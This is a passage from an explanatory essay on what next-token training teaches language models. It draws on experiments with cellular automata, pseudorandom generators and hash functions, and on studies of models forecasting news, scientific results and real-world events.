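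The proof uses a good predictor as a test for randomness. Suppose an efficient predictor gives some strings at least 2^t times the probability they would have under uniform guessing. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so a truly random string is one of these with a probability of at most 2^(−t). For the generator's output, the probability is at most 2^(−t) + ε, because otherwise the predictor could be used to distinguish that output from a random string. Summing these bounds over t from 1 to n shows that the predictor saves at most 1 + nε bits on average compared with uniform guessing. A constant-length program that guesses uniformly already achieves a total of n + c bits, so the best program cannot be much longer than this uniform-guessing program.

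Kulveit's objection holds completely in this case. The generator is short and fast, but an efficient learner that does not know the seed gains almost nothing by looking for it.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. This area is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time, and small if it never falls, as with random digits, or falls at once, as with a simple pattern. A more rigorous method trains a second network on text generated by the first and adds up the divergence between them. It usually gives lower estimates but ranks different kinds of data in a similar order.

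The area has a simple formula if the loss on a dataset of D tokens falls towards its floor as (D₀/D)^β:

S ≈ β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

Finzi and colleagues take their constants from Hoffmann's fit for language (β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens). With these constants, a trillion tokens contain about 62 billion nats of structure, or 11 gigabytes. The remaining loss is about 1.85 trillion nats, so structure is only about 3% of the total. These figures assume unlimited computation, and the area method tends to overestimate structure. In the smaller experiments, web text had more structure than chess games or small pictures, and over 99% of the information in the pictures was unpredictable to the models.

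### Three rules for a row of cells

Training the same model on three simple processes, all elementary cellular automata, can give very different results. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule, one of 256 possible, computes a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later, without showing them the steps in between.

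| Rule | How it sets each cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of the left neighbour | Low | Low | Falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | Copies the left neighbour, and flips the copy if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | Almost none | Does not fall |
| 54 | Flips the cell if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High | Keeps falling slowly |

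Rule 15 is easy because 48 flips cancel out. If the row is treated as a ring, each cell ends up with the value that started 48 places to its left, so a model only has to learn to copy. Rule 30 is almost as simple to write down, and the first row completely determines the last, so in principle all the loss is reducible. Yet when Rule 30 was applied 48 times, the models predicted the last row no better than chance.

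Under rule 54, small shapes travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A model can learn to recognise these shapes and predict where they will go. A description of how the shapes behave is longer than the rule, but using it takes less computation than applying the rule at every step. So the training taught the models about the process, but mostly about its large-scale behaviour.

Showing the intermediate steps can change what a model learns. In another experiment, models predicted the result of applying rule 54 for 64 steps. Some had to write out 16 rows, one for every four steps, while others predicted only the final row. The models that wrote out 16 rows did worse with little computation, but beyond a certain amount they suddenly did better, and their estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned to apply the rule repeatedly, which takes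 a shorter program. Writing out only 2, 4 or 8 rows gave no advantage. This suggests that a worked solution in the training text teaches the underlying method better than a bare answer, if the steps are small enough.

### Running a process backwards

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of the rule 30 cellular automaton from the row eight steps earlier, and the loss reached its theoretical minimum. When the transformers had to predict the earlier row from the later one, the loss stayed above that minimum. The researchers chose rule 30 because it is believed to be one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to reverse.

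They also prove a general version of this gap. Suppose X is a random string of n bits and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that maps every X to a different Y of the same length. For a predictor limited to polynomial time, the total time-bounded entropy is higher when Y comes first, and the difference grows faster than log n.

Putting the text in an order that is harder to predict can teach a model more if the problem is partly solvable. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either with the moves before the final position or with the position first. The second order is harder because recovering the moves from a position requires knowledge of how games develop, while working out the position from the moves is routine. Models that saw the position first had a higher loss but learned more structure. After further training on 50,000 examples, they did as well as the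 others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, because the models learned more from a prediction problem that was harder than recording the game. But a final chess position contains many clues to the moves that led to it, while a digest is designed to contain no usable clue to its message. The advantage also disappeared when the models had little computation.

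### Hiding part of the input

In a detective novel, the author can choose the murderer first and write the clues to fit. A reader has to work backwards from the clues to predict the name. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this example in a 2019 talk, and Finzi and colleagues turn it into an experiment in which they can control exactly how much the model has to work out.

A program generated random rows of 32 cells and applied rule 30 to each for four steps. The model saw the starting row with h of its cells missing and had to predict the complete final row, one cell at a time. The program never had to infer the missing cells, because it applied the rule to the full row before deleting them.

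A smaller case shows what the best predictor does. Take a ring of six cells, apply rule 30 once, and hide the first two cells. If the visible cells are 0, 1, 1, 0, there are four possibilities:

| Hidden cells | Next row |
|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 |

Suppose the hidden cells are 0 and 1. Three of the four candidates start with 1, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 3/4 and has a loss of 0.42 bits. Seeing the 1 rules out the first candidate. Two of the remaining three have 1 in second place, which gives a loss of 0.58 bits. The two candidates left differ in the third cell, so the loss there is 1 bit. After that, only one candidate remains, and the predictor gets every other cell right with no loss. The total is 2 bits, one for each hidden cell.

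Finzi and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. For each value of h they tested, from 0 to 5, the total loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value. The networks had therefore learned to use the early cells of the answer to infer the missing input, although nothing in the data showed them how. Estimated epiplexity also rose as the researchers hid more cells, so the networks had to learn more than the generating program contained.

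The computation needed to reach the minimum grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the network in effect tries all 2^h ways of filling in the hidden cells and discards those that do not match the output so far. The loss curves do not prove this, since a different method could require as much computation.

Five hidden cells give only 32 candidates, but 20 would give about a million, and a hash of a random version-4 UUID has 2^122, or about 5 × 10^36. The experiment did not test numbers close to these larger ones, but if the trend continues, no feasible amount of training would be enough.

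This search also lowers the loss only slightly. After four steps of rule 30, each cell depends on only nine cells of the original row: the one in the same position and four on each side. Hiding h neighbouring cells can therefore affect at most h + 8 cells of the answer. A model that computed the unaffected cells and gave each affected cell a 50% chance of being 0 or 1 would have a loss of at most h + 8 bits, compared with the minimum of h. The search therefore lowers the loss by at most 8 bits per row, however many cells are hidden, while the computation it needs doubles with each hidden cell.

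These results give some support to both sides of the 2023 debate. Training did make the networks infer something the generator never had to infer, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. But it did so only while the search took little computation, and a model with limited computation would soon gain more by improving its predictions elsewhere, as Kulveit argued.

### When the missing information is easy to infer

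Inferring what is missing is much easier when a model can do it by counting. Finzi and colleagues also used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had eight symbols and its own table of probabilities. The model saw part of the table, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated using the full table.

For a symbol whose probabilities are visible, the model can simply look them up. For the others, it has to estimate them from the sequence so far. If C has appeared 20 times and A came next 12 times, a good estimate for A after the next C is

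(12 + 1)/(20 + 8) = 46%,

by the same rule as for a coin of unknown bias, extended to eight outcomes. The generating program only ever looks probabilities up. A model that learned to do only what the program does would have a higher loss wherever the table is incomplete.

The trained models learned to look up the visible probabilities first and to estimate the missing ones later, and they reached the loss that requires both. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the model saw all or none of it, because only the mixed case required both methods. Finzi and colleagues suspect there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data, but have not proved it.

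A model can also learn something useful when it can't recover the information it needs for an accurate prediction. Finzi and colleagues trained a model on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of moving air in which small differences grow exponentially. They gave it the starting point to 10 bits of precision and asked it to predict a state so far ahead that it would have needed more than 40 bits. Its loss was nearly the same as that of a model that did not see the starting point, but its predictions reproduced the system's butterfly-shaped long-run distribution quite well. The model had learned which states are common and which never occur.

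### Learning weak random number generators

Many programs use random number generators that are fast but not secure. The simplest kind is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the last:

x(t + 1) = [a × x(t) + c] mod m.

The modulus m sets the range of the numbers, and "mod" means taking the remainder after division. With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, a generator that starts at 1 begins 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2. Odd and even numbers alternate, though the sequence looks disordered. The remainders after division by 4 also repeat, as 1, 0, 3, 2, and any two numbers eight places apart differ by exactly 8. In binary, the lowest digit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, and the next every 8.

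In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on such sequences and tested them with values of a and c not in the training data. With a fixed modulus m, the models reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to 2^32, about 4.3 billion. The number of earlier values they needed to see grew only as about m^(1/4), so a modulus 16 times as large doubled the context required.

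The researchers found that a one-layer model trained with a modulus of 2,048 uses these repeating digits. Its internal representations group numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 4 and higher powers of 2. To predict the next number, it looks back as many positions as the largest power of 2 that fits in the context and copies the lowest binary digits of the number there. Its accuracy therefore jumps each time the context reaches a new power of 2. When the researchers blocked its attention to every position except the one it copies from, it could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

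A harder version of the task used moduli that the model had never seen. Models with fewer than three layers did badly. In a model that succeeded, the researchers found an attention head that picks out the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus. When they replaced this head's output with its output from a sequence whose modulus was half as large, the model often predicted numbers below the smaller modulus.

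These models learned the process well enough to predict generators they had never seen, so they were not repeating memorized sequences. But they rely mainly on a repetition that follows from the generator's arithmetic, whereas the generator itself multiplies and adds, using only the previous step. It is still unclear how the models compute the highest digits.

Permuted congruential generators hide this repetition. They keep the state hidden and output only part of it, scrambled by shifting, combining and rotating its binary digits. The popular Python library NumPy uses one by default. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) found that transformers with about 50 million parameters could predict the output of small versions.

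| Generator | Largest modulus tested | Earlier numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, modulus fixed in training | 2^32 | Grows as about m^(0.25), for 100% accuracy |
| Linear, unseen modulus | 2^16 | Grows as m^(0.24) to m^(0.33), for 60% accuracy |
| Permuted | 2^22 | About half the square root of m, for 90% accuracy |

The models predicted well even when part of each state was hidden. In a simpler test with a modulus of 2^16, they received only the top binary digit of each state, which makes the sequence look like coin tosses. By the 256th digit, their predictions were correct 95% of the time.

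Training was the greater obstacle. With a modulus of 2^20, a model trained from scratch was still only 4% accurate after 75,000 steps, even when given more than 600 earlier numbers. To train models on generators of this size, Tao and Barkeshli had to start from a model that had already learned a smaller modulus, and mixing in a few easier sequences helped further. Web text is unlikely to present random number generators to a language model in order of difficulty.

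NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held at that size, a model would need about 9 × 10^18 earlier numbers to predict its output. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the full-size generator's state from just 64 outputs, although it can take 20,000 hours of processor time and the attacker has to know the generator's design. The output therefore does contain a predictable pattern, but mathematicians found it by studying the design, while the transformers had to find patterns from the numbers alone.

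A model may be able to run a generator even if it fails to learn one in training. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can be built to run both a linear congruential generator and the Mersenne Twister, another widely used design. The proof relies on parameters set by hand, which training may never reach.

### Has any model learned a hash from examples?

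No one seems to have published a case of a model learning a full standard hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, from examples of messages and digests. Researchers have had some success with heavily weakened versions. *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds* (2019) reports networks that could sometimes reverse one round of SHA-1, which has 80. With two rounds, the networks got at least ten bits wrong, and with more rounds they soon got more bits wrong than right. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) likewise describes partial success against reduced versions of ciphers and none against properly designed full ones.

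A model can still predict particular digests by memorising them, which lowers its loss without teaching it anything about the hash function. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) compared the loss of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on hashes from its training data with its loss on random strings of the same length. One SHA-512 hash appeared only 12 times in the training data, yet the model's loss on it was ten standard deviations below the average for random strings. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise assumes that a model may know the MD5 hash of a common word such as "hello" but cannot compute the hash of a new string without a tool.

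Between memorising digests and computing them correctly, there is little a model can learn that lowers the loss. A program that gets one early step of SHA-256 wrong produces digests that match the right ones no better than chance, so getting most of the steps right does not reduce the loss. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) studies a related problem in theory. If the functions a network might have to learn give almost unrelated outputs, the gradient carries very little information about which one is correct, and changing the architecture does not solve this.

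However, models can learn about hash functions from other text. The specification of SHA-256 is public, as are many programs that implement it, some with worked examples. A model that has learned the specification could in principle follow it step by step in writing, or write a program and run it. It would then have learned the process from people's descriptions, much as Christiano suggested, and almost nothing from the digests themselves. This would only help it compute digests from inputs, since knowing exactly how a hash works does not make it practical to reverse.

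The theorems about reversed order and secure generators both assume that one-way functions exist, which is unproven. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are not evidence that next-token training on digests or encrypted text teaches a model to break them, because the companies have withheld their methods and a model might find such a flaw by reasoning about an algorithm's published design.

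## What does a model learn from news and experimental results it could not have known?

News and experimental results are more predictable than random digits but less predictable than facts that follow from a rule. Nobody can name the winner of next week's election with certainty, but someone who has read the polls will do better than chance. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting such text as well as the evidence allows, which is why Yudkowsky used news and experimental results as examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. However, people write most of the text about an event after it has happened, so a model can often remember the outcome instead of forecasting it.

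### What the loss rewards

Suppose the training text reports thousands of drug trials, and 30% of the drugs work. A model that has learned only this base rate has an average loss of 0.61 nats on the word that reveals the result, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns each result a probability of 50%. Now suppose that half of the drugs act on a proven cause of the disease, and that 50% of those drugs work, compared with 10% of the others. A model that can distinguish the two groups has an average loss of 0.51 nats, so learning which drugs act on a proven cause lowers the loss by about 0.10 nats per trial.

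Overconfidence increases the loss here as much as it did for the weighted coin. A model that gave "failed" a probability of 99% in every trial would have an average loss of 1.39 nats, more than twice the loss from predicting the base rate.

A single number can be partly predictable and partly random. If a paper reports an accuracy of 73.4%, earlier work may give good reason to expect the 7, weaker reason to expect the 3 and almost none to expect the 4. The best prediction spreads probability over a range of plausible values, and for the last digit it does so almost as evenly as for a random digit in a UUID.

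The loss depends on what people write, which can differ from what happens. Newspapers rarely report that a bank did not fail today, and journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. A model that is well calibrated on published text may therefore assign too much probability to dramatic events and large effects. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, instructs its own models to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

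### One forecast and ninety-nine chances to remember

Suppose a model assigns an outcome a probability of 30%, the outcome happens, and 100 articles in the training set report it. The model's loss on the first article is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats. If the model stored the outcome at once and assigned it 99.9% from then on, the other 99 articles would add only 0.1 nats in total. If it never stored the outcome, its loss would be 1.20 nats on each article, or 120 nats in all.

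Remembering the outcome therefore reduces the total loss by about 119 nats. Raising the original forecast from 30% to 60% would reduce it by 0.69 nats, because the forecast matters only for the first article. The forecast also accounts for very little of the total loss. If each article has 500 tokens and an average loss of 2 nats per token, the total loss over the 100 articles is 100,000 nats, and the loss from first encountering the outcome is about 0.001% of that.

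Real models need several exposures to store a fact, so a good initial forecast matters more. Suppose each article doubles the odds the model gives the true outcome. Its total loss over the 100 articles is then 2.97 nats if it starts at 30% and 1.11 if it starts at 60%. The better forecast now reduces the loss by about 1.9 nats, but remembering the outcome still reduces it by more than 117, compared with staying at 30% throughout.

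Most documents also state the result early, so the model has to forecast it only at the few tokens where it first appears. Once a headline has named the winner, the model can copy the name in the rest of the article. A paper's abstract usually states the main finding, so in the results section the model has to predict only the details that the abstract left out.

Developers usually shuffle their training documents, which weakens the test further. If the documents include one preview of an election and 100 reports of its result, the preview has only a 1 in 101 chance of coming first, so the model will usually have read about the result before it reads the preview. But the preview's author did not know the result, so to predict the text well, the model still has to learn what polls, bookmakers and experts expected at the time. Previews can therefore teach a model how people forecast even if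 it has already seen the outcome, which fits Christiano's view that much of a model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning.

Scientific results may give a stronger training signal for forecasting than news does. If a minor finding appears in only one paper, remembering it does not reduce the model's loss on later text, and all of the loss on the finding itself comes from failing to forecast it.

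Anyone who tests a model on past events has to rule out recall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes how a model can learn both that a company announced a loan and that its share price then rose sharply. If the model is later shown the announcement and asked for a forecast, it may remember the rise rather than predict it. The proposed check is to give the model only the company's name and a date and ask which way the price moved. A model that has never seen coverage of that day should decline to answer, while a confident answer suggests recall.

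### Training that stops at a date

A surer way to rule out recall is to train a model only on text written before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this with twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models then predicted share returns from 61,000 company headlines. Training on text from the period being predicted added 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) of return per standard deviation. Models trained only on earlier text still made useful predictions, so recall does not explain all of the models' success.

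He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, describe the accuracy of models like these as a conservative lower bound on how well models can forecast without leakage. A strict cutoff leaves less text to learn from, so a larger model with the same cutoff might do better.

A training cutoff is hard to enforce because archives contain later additions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still wrote "Digitized by Google". The paper's own model has a cutoff of 1913, and another family, Ranke-4B, has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. If the archive is clean, researchers can ask such models to forecast a war or an invention whose history the models have not read.

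Other developers train in date order. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) started with models trained on early text and continued training them year by year, saving a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *TiC-LM* (2025) extends the idea to 114 monthly snapshots of the web. It cites evidence from many fields that models perform worse as the time between their training text and the test text grows. The world and its vocabulary change, so even a well-trained model's forecasts should get worse the longer it goes without new data.

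Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested how training on data in date order affects a model's knowledge. They invented 25,000 people whose employers, cities and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained small GPT-2-style models on the same records, either in date order or shuffled. The shuffled models could answer questions about any year. The date-ordered models could answer questions about the latest period well but no longer about earlier ones, and this pattern repeated on each pass through the data.

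The difference comes from how much knowing the year lowers the loss. For a person and attribute I, knowing the year Y lowers the best possible loss on the attribute's value V by the conditional mutual information MI(V; Y | I), which is the information the year adds about the value when the person and attribute are already known. In a short stretch of date-ordered records, a person usually has the same employer throughout, so the year adds almost no information and the model can do without it. In shuffled records, different employers for the same person appear close together, and the model has to use the year to predict the right one.

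The date-ordered models also needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps than the shuffled ones to learn a changed fact or a fact about a new person, mainly because their gradients were larger at the start of the update. Zhao and Zhu measured recall and updating, so their experiment doesn't show whether date order improves forecasts. Date order would at least let a model read each preview before the outcome. But the 99 later reports would still be in the training data, so remembering the outcome would still reduce loss far more than forecasting it.

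### Choosing between two abstracts

Scientific papers offer a more direct test of what next-token training teaches. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "increases" to "decreases" and adjusting the rest to match. The researchers computed the probability a model assigned to each version and counted the more probable one as its choice, so the model never had to answer a question in words.

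The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Restricting the human answers to the 20% with the highest self-rated expertise on each item raised the experts' score only to 66.2%. These models were of the Llama 2 generation, some with just 7 billion parameters, so the scores are out of date. The comparison between base models and their chat versions is still informative, because the base models did better. The ability came from next-token training, and post-training made it worse or at least harder to measure this way.

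Several checks suggest that the models were not recalling the abstracts. A memorised passage tends to be easy for the model to predict but hard for an ordinary compression program to compress. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. That check could miss faint traces, since papers known to be in some models' training data did not show the pattern either. Accuracy was also no higher for papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts. In the most convincing check, Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and all the test items, and it also beat the experts.

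When the models saw only the sentences containing the changed result, their accuracy fell sharply, so they must have been comparing the result with the background and methods rather than just spotting awkward edits. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model that sees a paper once learns general patterns from it rather than storing a copy, as we would expect from the loss arithmetic.

BrainBench is easier than forecasting a result, because the model is given two finished abstracts, conclusions included, and only has to pick the more coherent one. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on backwards text did as well as ordinary ones. This makes sense because a perfect predictor would give an abstract the same total probability in either direction. A model can therefore do well on BrainBench by working from results back to methods, which is impossible when forecasting a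 new experiment.

Luo and colleagues also call the models calibrated, but they showed only that more confident choices were more often right. A model could pass that test while assigning 99% confidence to choices that are right 80% of the time.

### Survey experiments

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked language models to forecast the sizes of effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions (*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*). GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts.

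Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature*, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, that covered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and more than 119,000 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 play many different respondents, with and without each treatment, and used the difference between the average responses as its forecast of the treatment's effect. These forecasts were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation between forecast and actual effects stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so recall is an unlikely explanation.

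GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. A correlation does not reveal this error, since a forecaster that doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation. We would expect a model that learned from journals that favour large effects to overestimate, but the way GPT-4 plays respondents could also cause the error. The correlations were lower on a second set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable with experts'.

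Training on individual answers improves a model's forecasts of how people respond in experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Fine-tuning brought their best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers in studies the model had not seen. That model has 14 billion parameters. The training data contains many independent answers to the same question, which ordinary text seldom provides.

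### Which research idea will work?

The outcome of AI research often depends on details that even experts find hard to judge. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two competing methods to a model and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. They asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

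Without further training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better, even with access to earlier papers. GPT-4.1 scored 77% after the researchers fine-tuned it on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs. The same training raised GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, only from 45% to 54%. The fine-tuning therefore seems to rely on knowledge GPT-4.1 had gained from more recent papers, though GPT-4.1 is also a generally stronger model.

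Each pair of ideas came from a single paper, and a paper's own method usually beats the older ones it is compared with, so a model could have scored well just by picking the newer idea. To check for this, Wen and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the newer idea had won and found similar accuracy in each group. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the model either.

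The comparison with people is weaker evidence because it covers only 45 pairs, all about language models. The system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five specialists got 22. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. On a separate set of 35 unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%, which is promising but also rests on few cases.

Later work supports the main result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at this kind of comparison. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 experiments on training and running AI models. Giving a model lessons drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its forecasts and the results by 0.27. Across 13 models,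 adding these lessons could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason longer.

### Good rankings, poor probabilities

A scientist who has to choose between experiments needs to know how likely each result is, as well as which is likelier. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

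p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Like the cross-entropy loss, the Brier score is the sum of a minimum set by the uncertainty itself and a penalty for stating the wrong probability. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) tested this on 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in one line of cancer cells. Half the hypotheses were true. The model saw up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result of the experiment that settled the question.

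Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol did so about 74% of the time. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than that of always answering 50%. Their probabilities were too low overall. This may be partly because the researchers balanced the test between true and false hypotheses, which are not equally common in the original data, so a lower starting probability could be right in the laboratory. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved somewhat but the rankings got worse.

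The researchers also measured how much each new result changed a model's belief. If a result raises the probability a model gives a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the result counts as evidence with a factor of 4. In a calibrated model, hypotheses that get such an increase should turn out true with odds four times as high as those whose probability did not change. The models overreacted to new results, and the order in which they read the evidence also affected their conclusions.

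Igoe and colleagues then trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, to minimise the Brier score or the cross-entropy on the outcome. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked true hypotheses above false ones 82% of the time. They also trained a version on two of the three areas of biology and tested it on the third, where it stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses.

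### Questions about the real future

A model cannot answer a question from memory if the answer does not exist yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects predictions on such questions and scores them once the answers are known. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from economic, financial and similar data. It compares models' predictions with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

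Language models have steadily improved at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.102 for a version of Grok 4.20 a year later. Superforecasters were then 0.017 ahead, and the institute expected models to catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions.

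Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in 2024 and that the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with systems answering new questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

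A different objection is that ForecastBench's market questions give every participant the current market price, which already sums up what many traders know. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a participant who simply copied the price would have beaten 442 of the 527 forecasters on the list in August. No forecaster had reliably done better than the price after allowing for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A high score on these questions therefore shows that a system does not make a good forecast worse, but is weaker evidence that it could have made one alone.

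The FutureEval tournaments avoid this by hiding the human professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. A team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Score of the bot team | Significant win for the professionals |
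|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In the spring tournament, the bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers, where a forecaster has to spread probability over a range, but lost on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus cautions that there were too few questions of each type to draw firm conclusions.

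Other observers now think bots forecast as well as the best humans or better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revises his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind after bots held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup as of August, though he also works with a company that builds such bots. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. He regards conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as a test that remains open. These questions test causal knowledge directly, but nobody can check what would have happened if the election had gone the other way.

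### What reward training and search add

The systems at the top of these rankings are more than base models. Developers have usually trained them further, given them access to news and combined many forecasts, so the rankings alone don't show how much of their skill comes from next-token training.

Reward training on resolved questions corrects the imbalance between recall and forecasting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to forecast real events and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This reward is the next-token loss with the sign reversed, but the model doesn't see the outcome until it has answered, and the whole reward depends on that outcome. In an ordinary article, the outcome would be one token among hundreds. The trained model beat both its starting model and a 235-billion-parameter model on log score, Brier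 score and calibration error.

News archives can supply forecasting questions in bulk. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used one language model to turn 250,000 articles into questions and another to remove clues to the answers, which left about 50,000 questions. After reward training on them, a model with 8 billion parameters became competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. Its improved calibration also carried over to other kinds of test, as it did in Igoe and colleagues' work.

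In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model learned to forecast while searching for information. After training on only about 2,100 questions, it narrowly beat every frontier model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5, and had the lowest calibration error. Its advantage came mostly from questions where the market price was between 30% and 70%. The largest and most reliable gains from training were in calibration and in how often the model submitted a forecast at all. Training also reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

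So few questions can hardly teach a model much about politics or economics. More likely, the model had already learned most of the relevant knowledge from next-token training, and reward training taught it to turn that knowledge into a sensible probability. The biology results fit this account. Igoe and colleagues found that rescaling a model's probabilities before this training, without changing its rankings, brought its calibration close to that of the trained models. But their training also improved the rankings, and fine-tuning by Wen and colleagues took a model from near-random choices to fairly accurate ones, so later training can also bring out knowledge that simple prompting does not.

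Written reasoning has had mixed results. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning left its accuracy on research ideas at about 48%, probably because most of that reasoning was poor. In biology, reasoning helped Qwen3 before training but made no real difference afterwards. Forecasting from many weak clues may depend less on step-by-step logic than mathematics does, though reasoning may matter more on questions that require a calculation or a search for documents.

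Search gives a model news published after its training ended. In the spring tournament, Metaculus gave 65 versions of ordinary models the same simple instructions, and the strongest versions also received a news summary. Only one of the 65, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20 among all the bots. The winning bot ran several searches in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind such specialised systems.

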